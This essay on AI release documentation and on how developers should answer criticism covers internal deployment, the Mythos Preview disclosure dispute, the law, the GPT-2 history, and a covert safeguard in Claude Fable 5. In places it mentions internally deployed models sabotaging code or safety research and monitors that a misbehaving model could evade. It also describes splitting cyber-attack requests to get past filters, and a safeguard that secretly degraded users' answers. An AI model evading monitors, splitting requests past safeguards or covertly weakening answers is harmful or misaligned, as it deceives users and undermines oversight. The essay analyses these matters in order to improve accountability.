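A company's internal use of a model can be risky even before the model is released. A model that writes the company's code or trains its successors could insert security flaws or distort safety research. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by such tasks, so a model that does them still counts as internally deployed if the company also sells it to the public.

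The suggested disclosures cover capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. Developers would say how an internal model differs from the public ones, what work it does, and whether it runs without human direction for minutes, hours or days. They would report what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how they have tried to defeat their own monitoring, which uses they forbid, and roughly how many staff have access.

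The share of human-reviewed changes is probably the most informative of these, because it shows how likely a person is to catch a mistake. Publishing it can embarrass a company that reviews very little, but that is a poor reason to keep quiet about a risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries can't fully remove the worry about embarrassment, and argue that developers gain from finding such problems early.

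Charnock and colleagues worry more that if a company announces it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. They would publish only rounded or summarised figures where these are enough, and give the rest to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. They also suggest running standard benchmarks at each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

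The sensible time to write the first version of a release record is when the company first makes substantial internal use of the model. The company can keep that version private while the model is secret, as long as it dates the record and later publishes what it can.

### When Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview

Before giving its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. It had never done this before an internal release. It then gave the model to a small group of outside customers. On 7 April it published the system card and the Alignment Risk Update, and announced Project Glasswing, a programme to let roughly 50 partners use the model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model "for several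 weeks", so the public analysis came weeks after the first outside use.

It is harder to settle whether this broke Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. The post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos when*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably broke this rule. Anthropic cited the rule in the system card to explain why it was publishing the analysis. According to the post, if giving the model to a limited set of partners counted as public deployment on 7 April, there is no principled reason why giving it to the launch partners earlier did not.

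A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, and they could not. On that reading, the rule never applied, and the passage in the card may have been left over from an earlier plan. Another participant dismissed this defence, saying that a company should stop making ambiguous commitments if it doesn't want critics to hold it to ones it never intended.

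The card supports both sides. Anthropic paraphrased the rule as applying when it "releases" a model, and wrote that it had decided to "release" Mythos Preview to a small number of partners. But a footnote a few pages later says that "the model has not been released". On balance, the critics have the better argument, because the commenter's reading would mean that Anthropic explained its own rule incorrectly, though the policy's wording is ambiguous enough that a breach is not certain.

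The policy also gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that an internal model posed significant extra risks. It published 42 days after internal use began. That could still have been on time, because the 30 days run from the determination, and outsiders do not know when or whether Anthropic made one. The Alignment Risk Update's rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models" does not show whether the extra risk was "significant". The post's author called this part of the complaint unclear, which seems right.

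The delay may have done little harm. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and even a short risk analysis would have revealed that the model existed. But Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported in April that the company had accidentally leaked the model's existence about two weeks earlier. The post's author also doubted that the timing mattered much for the largest dangers, but thought a company that cannot follow a simple checklist is likely to struggle with harder judgements under pressure.

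Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by saying when outsiders first had access to the model and whether it counted that access as public deployment. It has made similar admissions before. Its policy page still lists places where it fell short of the policy's first version, including a set of tests it finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic refined the rule on these updates in May 2026, and its changelog does not mention the dispute. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, still uses the phrase "publicly deploy" and counts the 30 days from the company's own determination. A better rule would count from an event that others can date, such as the first use by anyone outside the company.

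### What to withhold, and how to say so

A developer may need to withhold material that could help criminals or rivals. It may also need to withhold details of its monitoring, since a misbehaving model could use them to avoid detection. A decision to withhold a trade secret needs the most scrutiny when the missing detail affects how dangerous the model looks.

A developer should mark each gap where it occurs and say what kind of information is missing, why, and who has seen the full text. Anthropic did much of this in the Alignment Risk Update. It gave two grounds for its redactions, misuse and commercial secrecy, and marked at least some of them with a note such as "redacted here for intellectual property protection". An internal team that challenges the company's reasoning could read the missing text, as could technical staff more broadly. Anthropic also promised the text to some outside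 reviewers and said it would ask all these readers whether the redactions were appropriate. Under the July policy, Anthropic must now disclose that each redaction in a Risk Report exists and aim to justify it briefly.

The same policy contains a good test of whether a company has redacted too much. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A developer whose release record fails this test should admit that the public must rely on someone else's assessment of the evidence, and say who made it if it can.

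Anthropic has also narrowed its promise to share the full Risk Report internally, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, because the company has grown and some of the information is highly sensitive. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer insiders who could object to a misleading public version.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover much of this ground, with different readers in mind.

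| | Who it covers | What the public gets | What officials get | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A report before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model; from the larger companies, also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | From the larger companies, summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months | In force since 1 January 2026 |
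| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety documents broadly like California's, after amendments in 2026 | Periodic reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it and provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | A full model report before the model goes on the EU market | The underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

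The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Code requires a model report that is close to a full release record. Developers must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, how they decided to proceed, and when their justification would no longer hold. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must also describe how they have used the model to develop or test other models. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, so most critics will never read it.

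California requires developers to publish more at release, but less about how they decided to release the model. SB 53 does not require a developer to name who approved a release or to describe the alternatives. Its rule on withholding is useful. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

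SB 53 also defines deployment more clearly than Anthropic's policy did. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The public does not need access. Whether the early use of Mythos Preview counted as deployment depends on the main purpose of the partners' access.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the statute would have required a report for GPT-4.1, because the statute's threshold depends on the computing power used in training, which OpenAI has not published for that model.

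SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count as breaking one. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a developer that makes precise promises is easier to fine.

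### How developers score

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, also measured how precise those promises are. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can say exactly where it disagrees with its mark.

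Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to technical difficulty. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practices would have earned 75%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.

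These scores measure what companies have promised, not what they publish when they release a model. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest, that scoring involves judgement, and that they mostly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Aviation is also a demanding standard for an industry this young. The scores date from 2025, so Anthropic's applies to a version of its policy that it has since rewritten.

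The low scores still matter for judging a release, because critics can hold a company to a promise only if both sides can tell when the company has broken it. Anthropic scored highest of the twelve, yet much of its critics' argument over Mythos Preview was about what "publicly deploy" means.

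## Deciding whether a criticism should change the decision

A developer that publishes its reasons will hear from people who think some of them are wrong. It cannot reopen a release every time somebody objects, but if it never does so, it will leave real mistakes in place. It should agree on a routine before any particular critic has annoyed it. Six steps cover most cases:

1. Restate the criticism in its strongest form.
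2. Work out what kind of criticism it is.
3. Ask whether anything the critic cannot see would change the critic's conclusion.
4. Find the cheapest check that could settle the matter.
5. Give the job to someone who did not make the decision.
6. Set a date for the answer.

Many complaints will take an hour or less, and the developer can deal with complaints that make the same point together.

### Restating and sorting the criticism

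Critics often write in anger or for a headline, so a company can usually find a weak sentence to rebut. Google could have disputed what the PauseAI UK letter said about the timing of Google's safety report, since the 2024 commitments left room for argument on that point. But this would not have answered the letter's stronger complaint, that Google had not explained which outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

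Sometimes nobody has yet made the best case against a decision. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote that he had read many responses but had not yet found a compelling argument for releasing the model. He thought a good argument would have to engage with what OpenAI's researchers had said. He then built one himself, although he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. A company can likewise build the best case for its critics' position, then ask them whether it represents their view fairly.

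The developer can then sort the criticism, because evidence that settles one kind of dispute may be useless in another.

| Kind of criticism | Example | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | A user finds a way round a model's cyber filters | Try to reproduce the finding |
| Error of reasoning | Even if GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", it does not follow that it needed no safety report | Check whether the conclusion follows; this may need no new tests |
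| Broken commitment | Anthropic published its risk discussion of Claude Mythos Preview weeks after outsiders began using the model | Compare the wording of the promise with the dates |
| Different values | Nobody should have Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, even if hospital software stays unpatched for longer | No test can settle it; explain whose interests came first and why |
| Objection to process | Google's safety council approved a release with no outsiders on it | Decide whether the process should change, even if the release stands |

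A single letter may contain several kinds of criticism, and the developer should separate them. It may be tempted to call an awkward factual criticism a difference in values, because then it has nothing to test. To guard against this, it can ask whether the critic would still object if the facts were as the developer believes. The dispute is about values only if the answer is yes. Even then, the critic may be right that the decision should change, for instance because the developer gave no weight to the people who would bear the risk.

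### What the critic cannot see

Suppose a security researcher reports that a new model will help users break into a computer network if they split the request into harmless-looking pieces. She does not know that the developer monitors accounts for suspicious patterns across many requests. Learning this might lead her to withdraw her criticism if the monitoring reliably catches split requests, but probably not if it takes two days to react.

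If a developer discounts a criticism because the critic lacks information, it should write down the specific fact she lacks. Outsiders never have the full picture, so a company could use that reason to dismiss any criticism. Private evidence can also make a criticism stronger. A critic would be more worried if she learned that the company's own testers had reported the same weakness before launch. When it is safe, the developer should tell her the missing fact and see how she responds.

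A missing fact may undermine one of a critic's arguments without affecting the others. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI should release GPT-2. One of his arguments was that the model's unselected output was much less coherent than the stories OpenAI had chosen to show. Alec Radford, who had helped build the model, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples, and Zhang published a correction saying that the raw output was much closer to the chosen stories than he had thought. His main argument, that people become harder to fool once they know what a technology can do, did not depend on the samples, and he still wanted OpenAI to release the model.

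### Finding a cheap check

In the security researcher's case, an engineer could try twenty split requests in an afternoon. The company should do that before it commissions a month of tests or writes a long reply.

Howard found an easy way to check the decision to withhold GPT-2 without any access to OpenAI. Withholding the model would protect people only until others could build their own, so he estimated what that would cost. He thought training it in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, which anyone could rent for roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. He concluded that OpenAI had probably allowed at least a couple of months for public discussion. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train such a model, while small organisations that wanted to study or counter the technology might not.

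### Who should review it, and by when

The people who approved a release have a reason to defend it, so someone else should judge the criticism. The original decision-makers should supply their evidence and explain their thinking. The reviewer needs access to everything they saw, and a way to reach someone who can reopen the decision. A small company may have to use a colleague from another team, or an outsider bound by confidentiality, as the reviewer. The company may, however, have reason to defer to formal assessors who have already examined the model.

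The date should come with a default that takes effect if the company misses it. For the split requests, the company might say that it will suspend the model's cyber functions on Friday unless the reviewer has reported by then. Without a default, the existing decision stays in force for as long as the company delays. OpenAI set a date in February 2019, when it promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy publicly again in six months, and it did so that August.

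### How much one objection should count

A short calculation shows how far an objection should move a developer. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, critics like the security researcher will object 60% of the time. If it does not, they will still object 15% of the time. Now imagine 10,000 releases like this one. Of the 500 with a serious flaw, critics object to 300. Of the 9,500 without one, they object to 1,425. That makes 1,725 releases with an objection, of which 300 have the flaw, or 17.4%. As a formula:

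P(flaw, given an objection) = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.174

The objection is probably a false alarm, but a serious flaw now seems more than three times as likely as it did before the objection. The critics could usually be wrong and this criticism could still be alarming.

An objection is weaker evidence of a flaw when the critic lacks context. Critics who cannot see how the developer monitors accounts will object to many releases that are safe. If this raises the rate of false alarms from 15% to 40%, there are 3,800 false alarms for every 300 correct objections, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw to only 7.3%.

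A second researcher who finds the problem independently can matter a great deal. If she has the original 15% false-alarm rate, the same calculation starts from 17.4% and ends at 45.7%. She is independent if she did her own work and would not have objected merely because the first critic did. Someone who reads the first researcher's post and repeats it adds nothing, however many followers he has. Likewise, the 60 parliamentarians who signed the letter to Google count as roughly one critic on any question of fact, though the number of signatures matters much more for judging what legislators want from AI companies.

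Next, the developer has to decide what to do at each level of risk. Suppose pausing the model would prevent the harm from a possible flaw, and the losses from pausing would be a tenth as large as that harm. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the flaw exists is above 10%.

| What the developer has heard | Chance of a serious flaw | Pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | No |
| One objection, with false alarms at 15% | 17.4% | Yes |
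| One objection, with false alarms at 40% | 7.3% | No |
| Two independent objections, with false alarms at 15% | 45.7% | Yes |
| One objection and a repetition of it | 17.4% | Yes |
| Silence from critics who examined the model | 2.4% | No |

A lack of criticism is reassuring only if competent critics had a chance to examine the model. If nobody outside the company can use it, the absence of complaints is no evidence that the deployment decision was sound.

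The developer can use the same arithmetic to decide which checks are worth running. Suppose the engineer's afternoon of testing would reveal 80% of real flaws and give a false alarm 20% of the time when there is no flaw. After one objection, at 17.4%, a bad result would raise the chance of a flaw to 45.7% and a clean one would lower it to 5%. The developer should therefore pause the model, run the test, and restore access if the result is clean. Even a weak criticism, with the chance of a flaw at 7.3%, can justify an afternoon of testing, since a bad result would raise the chance to 24% and justify a pause.

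Some checks cannot change a decision, whatever their result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a woman with a 5% chance of cancer who has agreed with her physician to start treatment only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Even a positive result would raise the chance only to 17.4%, so she would go untreated either way and should skip the X-ray. A company should ask which result would make it act differently before it orders another round of tests.

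### Limits of the calculation

Two people can agree that the chance of a flaw is 17.4% and still disagree about whether to pause. The 10% threshold came from comparing the harm of a flaw with the harm of a pause, and that comparison depends on values. A company may count its lost revenue in full and give less weight to an operation that a hospital has to cancel. A critic may think that no benefit to users justifies a serious risk to people who never agreed to it. A precise threshold can make a moral choice look technical, so the developer should publish how it weighed these things.

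The calculation also assumes that a large enough benefit can offset any harm, even permanent harm. A developer cannot recall a downloadable model after publishing it, so it should be willing to delay publication for a less than 10% chance of a flaw, especially if a check will soon produce an answer. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If criminals attack a hospital through a security hole that the model would have found, giving the hospital access later will not help the patients.

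The most serious problem is that the developer itself estimates how reliable its critics are. In the example, it should pause if it thinks the false-alarm rate is below about 28%, and continue if it thinks the rate is higher. An irritated manager can easily convince himself that the rate is 30% rather than 15%, and nobody could prove him wrong, because both numbers are guesses.

The developer can limit this by writing down its estimates before any objection arrives and letting the reviewer change them. It can also count how many past objections turned out to be correct, including vague doubts such as those of the testers whom OpenAI overruled before a GPT-4o update in 2025. But a developer that never investigates objections will record every real flaw it missed as a false alarm, so the reviewer should thoroughly investigate a random sample of the objections that the developer dismissed.

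### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Pausing a model with a 17.4% chance of a serious flaw and leaving one online with a 7.3% chance are both the right decisions on these numbers, regardless of the outcome. A developer that pauses will find no serious flaw about five times in six, and its staff may remember only the interruption. It will regret leaving the model online about one time in fourteen.

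People find it hard to judge a decision only by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In the first of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had given higher marks to the decisions that turned out well.

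In another experiment, students judged choices between gambles and learned what the rejected option would have paid. They rated a choice lower if the rejected option would have done better. People may likewise think less of a developer's decision to hold a model back if a rival releases a similar model and it goes well.

Another of the experiments shows the error especially clearly. Students imagined a classmate who bet on cards for both of them, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. Switching decks made sense after a loss, which suggested that the unknown deck was a poor one, but not after a win. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

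The samples were small, particularly in the first experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes an online replication of that experiment with 692 people, which found that the outcome of a decision affects how people judge its quality.

Critics sometimes have to judge a decision by its results, and sometimes they are right to. The students in Baron and Hershey's study had all the information the physician had, but people outside an AI company don't have all the information the company has. Baron and Hershey accept that someone in that position can reasonably take a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. A developer therefore cannot fairly accuse its critics of outcome bias while keeping its reasons secret. If it wants them to judge the decision on what it knew at the time, it has to show them what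 it knew, which is one purpose of a dated release record.

The company's own reviewer can read that record, and so has much less excuse for judging the decision by its outcome. According to Baron and Hershey, knowing about outcome bias is not enough to remove it. The reviewer should therefore record a verdict before learning how the decision turned out, if that is still possible.

### GPT-2 and the charge of excess caution

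OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is a good test of this advice, because critics accused the company of being too careful and we now know much of what happened afterwards.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including fake news, impersonation and spam. The company published a version with about 8% as many parameters and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

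OpenAI had seen much more of the full model's output than its critics had. But it had no measurements of how much harm the model would do, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while people discussed the consequences.

According to IEEE Spectrum, some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's power to create hype and of ignoring the field's custom of sharing models. The researcher Zachary Lipton called the technology "unremarkable". The Next Web did not find GPT-2 scary either, and thought the headlines should simply have reported a better text generator. It attributed the burst of alarming stories on a single day to a press embargo, which it considered normal practice. Whether GPT-2 was dangerous was a question of fact, but the complaint about sharing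 was mostly about values. OpenAI had not broken a promise, because its charter had already said it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published.

Howard thought calling the model unremarkable missed the point. It contained no great technical advance, but OpenAI had shown people what such a model could do, which he considered the hard part of developing a technology.

Zhang's more substantial argument distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as software for faking photographs. He argued that society can control destructive technologies only by restricting access, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Everyone had learned to doubt photographs, he said, so Photoshop had not ruined society. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, disputed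 the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Zhang's comparison is also weaker for spam, because the trouble comes partly from volume, which sceptical readers still have to deal with. But he sensibly asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought a delay was necessary.

OpenAI promised a date for further discussion but not for release. In May 2019 it announced a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. It released a version with roughly a quarter of the full model's parameters and shared the two largest versions with selected research partners. OpenAI said its decision took account of advice from stakeholders and experts, but it did not say which arguments had persuaded it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the critics influenced the decision.

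In August, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 about half the size of the full model. By then, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months but said that misuse of the August version, or a worrying result from a partner, could change the plan.

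*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, then reported that two master's students with no previous experience with language models had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2, using about $50,000 of computing. The students published it for anyone to use. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. Their result was new evidence for Howard's estimate of the cost, and it left OpenAI with little to protect by withholding its own version.

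OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, nine months after announcing it. Readers surveyed by Cornell gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's program for detecting the model's text was right about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

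For the reasons Baron and Hershey give, the lack of visible misuse does not show that the critics were right about the February decision. OpenAI did not know how people would use the model, it could release the model later but could not take it back once released, and it promised to review the decision within six months. On that evidence a short delay was reasonable, even though it would probably not have stopped a well-funded government.

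The last stage is harder to defend. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release. That had some value for research, but it was no longer a safety reason for withholding the model. When the students published their model, OpenAI should have brought its release date forward. The mistake was probably small, since it delayed researchers by a few months at most.

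Developers still have no standard schedule for staged releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that serious research on social effects takes weeks to years, and that a staged plan can fail before the research is done. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

Critics brought up GPT-2 again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic, and accused them of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release". That history is relevant because someone who has raised false alarms deserves less trust the next time. But GPT-2 is only one earlier case, and OpenAI had expressed doubt about its own decision at the time. The evidence also differed.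 The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* noted that Anthropic said its model had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers, whereas OpenAI had mostly described what people might do with GPT-2.

Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, made a more careful objection. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 exploitable flaws, so the question was how much better Mythos Preview was. It scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, but Newport thought it hard to judge the difference while Anthropic kept the model private. Anthropic could make the difference easier to judge without releasing the model by letting a few independent sceptics run both models on the same software and publish how many real flaws each found.

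## Writing the public answer

Once a reviewer has reached a verdict on a criticism, the developer has to tell the critic, and everyone else who followed the dispute. An adequate answer has six parts:

1. The criticism, in words the critic would accept.
2. What the developer concedes.
3. What it disputes, and on what evidence.
4. What it cannot show, and why.
5. What will change, and by when.
6. Who is responsible for the answer.

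An answer to the security researcher who reported the split requests might read as follows (the names and numbers are invented):

> Dr Shah reported on 3 March that users can get our model to help them break into a network by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. She is right. We tried 20 split requests and the model helped with seven. She also wrote that we would never notice such an attack. We disagree, because our monitoring flagged six of the seven, although the slowest flag took 31 hours. We are not publishing how the monitoring works, since that would help people avoid it. Two outside testers have read the full description, and Dr Shah may speak to them. By 20 March we will either cut the delay to two hours or switch off the model's cyber functions.
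>
> Maria Lindqvist, head of safeguards

Dr Shah can check almost all of this by running her own split requests, questioning the testers, and looking again on 20 March. Other companies can learn from the 31-hour figure how long an attacker might have inside their networks, though a press office would probably want to cut that figure.

Someone with authority over the cyber functions should sign the public answer, because no one else can promise to switch them off. If staff face harassment, the signature can be a job title instead of a name.

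### Lessons from regulators and company boards

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, accept comments and explain the final rule in writing. Courts have held that it must also respond to significant comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court said that a comment is significant if it raises a point relevant to the decision and would, if accepted, require a change to the proposed rule.

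This filter would suit an AI developer because it doesn't depend on how famous or numerous the critics are. An agency that receives 10,000 copies of the same letter can answer the point once, but it must still answer a good point that only one person made. *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977) concerned a Food and Drug Administration rule that required processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that the heat would ruin whitefish as a product. The agency never answered them, and an appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor.

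Answering public comments takes agencies a long time because they write very long responses, expecting opponents to sue over any gap. A developer that did the same might finish after its model was obsolete. It should use the agencies' filter for deciding which criticisms to answer, but write shorter answers. It should also remember that its critics are in a weaker position than an agency's, since they usually cannot challenge a bad answer in court.

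"Comply or explain" is an approach from corporate governance for handling standards that an organization hasn't met. Britain's Cadbury Committee proposed in 1992 that listed companies should state whether they followed its code of practice and give reasons for any departure. For instance, a company could let one person serve as both chair and chief executive if it told shareholders why. Under the current UK Corporate Governance Code, a company should explain the background to a departure, give a clear rationale and, if the departure is temporary, say when it should end.

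A developer could treat its own safety framework in this way. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, it could have said so that day, explained why, and given a date for the card. A known weakness of the method is that companies can give explanations too general to help shareholders judge a particular departure. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations.

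### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in the powerful Mythos class that the general public could use. It came with extra safeguards. If a user asked about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be copying the model's abilities into another model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user.

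Anthropic treated requests for help with frontier AI development differently, including requests for help building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or changing a small part of the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original wording of the system card, which said that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". A researcher could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer without being told.

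According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it worried most about people willing to ignore those terms.

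Researchers found the paragraph in the 319-page card within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes their objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that this "secret sabotage" helped those who argue that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who had once tried to make the best case for releasing GPT-2, argued that Anthropic would keep using its own top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

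Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter for AI research, as it did for biology. About a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post to developers in which the company explained its original decision. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly with few false alarms. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Starting that week, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see a notice. Developers who used Fable through their own programs would get a reason for each refusal.

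### What Anthropic conceded and what it kept

Anthropic apologised for concealing the restriction, but it kept the restriction. Its answers to the main objections were uneven.

| Objection | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Users could not tell when the safeguard was weakening their answers | Conceded, with a visible replacement starting that week |
| The safeguard would hit legitimate research | Disputed in part: most AI work would be unaffected, but false alarms might rise for a while, and Anthropic gave no date for reducing them |
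| Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether | Rejected, on grounds of safety, its terms of service and national security |
| Anthropic would go on using its own best model for frontier research | Not addressed in its post to developers or in the statements that Fortune quoted |

The first answer is close to a model response. Anthropic named the mistake, explained how it happened, said what would change and did not spend a week defending itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the reversal an A+ but the explanation only a B−, because Anthropic could have taken more responsibility for the error and said more about how it happened. The apology also came from a spokesperson and a company account, with no individual's name on it.

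The visible safeguard lets attackers find out what triggers it, so Anthropic has to block a wider range of requests. thezvi still preferred it to the hidden version, even if it caught ten times as many requests. In a million requests, that would mean 3,000 visible downgrades instead of 300 hidden ones, but with the hidden version, the people who made the other 999,700 requests couldn't know that their answers had not been downgraded.

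Keeping the restriction was defensible because a company has no general duty to help rivals build competing products, and users who trigger the filter still get a capable model. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. He could see from the company's answer that it had not, but readers who saw only the apology might have missed that. When a company apologises for how it enforced a rule, it should say in the same statement whether it is keeping the rule.

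The reasons for the restriction are less clear than they should be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cited the danger of accelerating less careful developers. After the criticism, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that the safeguard also stopped foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the United States and its allies in chips. Both reasons may be sincere, but a section heading in the system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", which suggests a third, competitive reason that several critics had suspected. Howard's point is also hardest to answer if the reason is safety, since Anthropic's own use of the model speeds up AI development too. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than other developers', but it should then offer evidence.

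Anthropic revised the card on 11 June and listed the revision in a changelog. It wrote there that the safeguard now falls back to an Opus model, but didn't mention that the original was hidden. A better correction would have kept the old paragraph beside the new one so that later readers could see what the argument was about.

### When critics lack context

A developer that rejects a criticism will often want to say that the critic lacks context. The developer's reviewer should already have written down which fact the critic is missing, so the answer can state that fact and show which part of the criticism it refutes.

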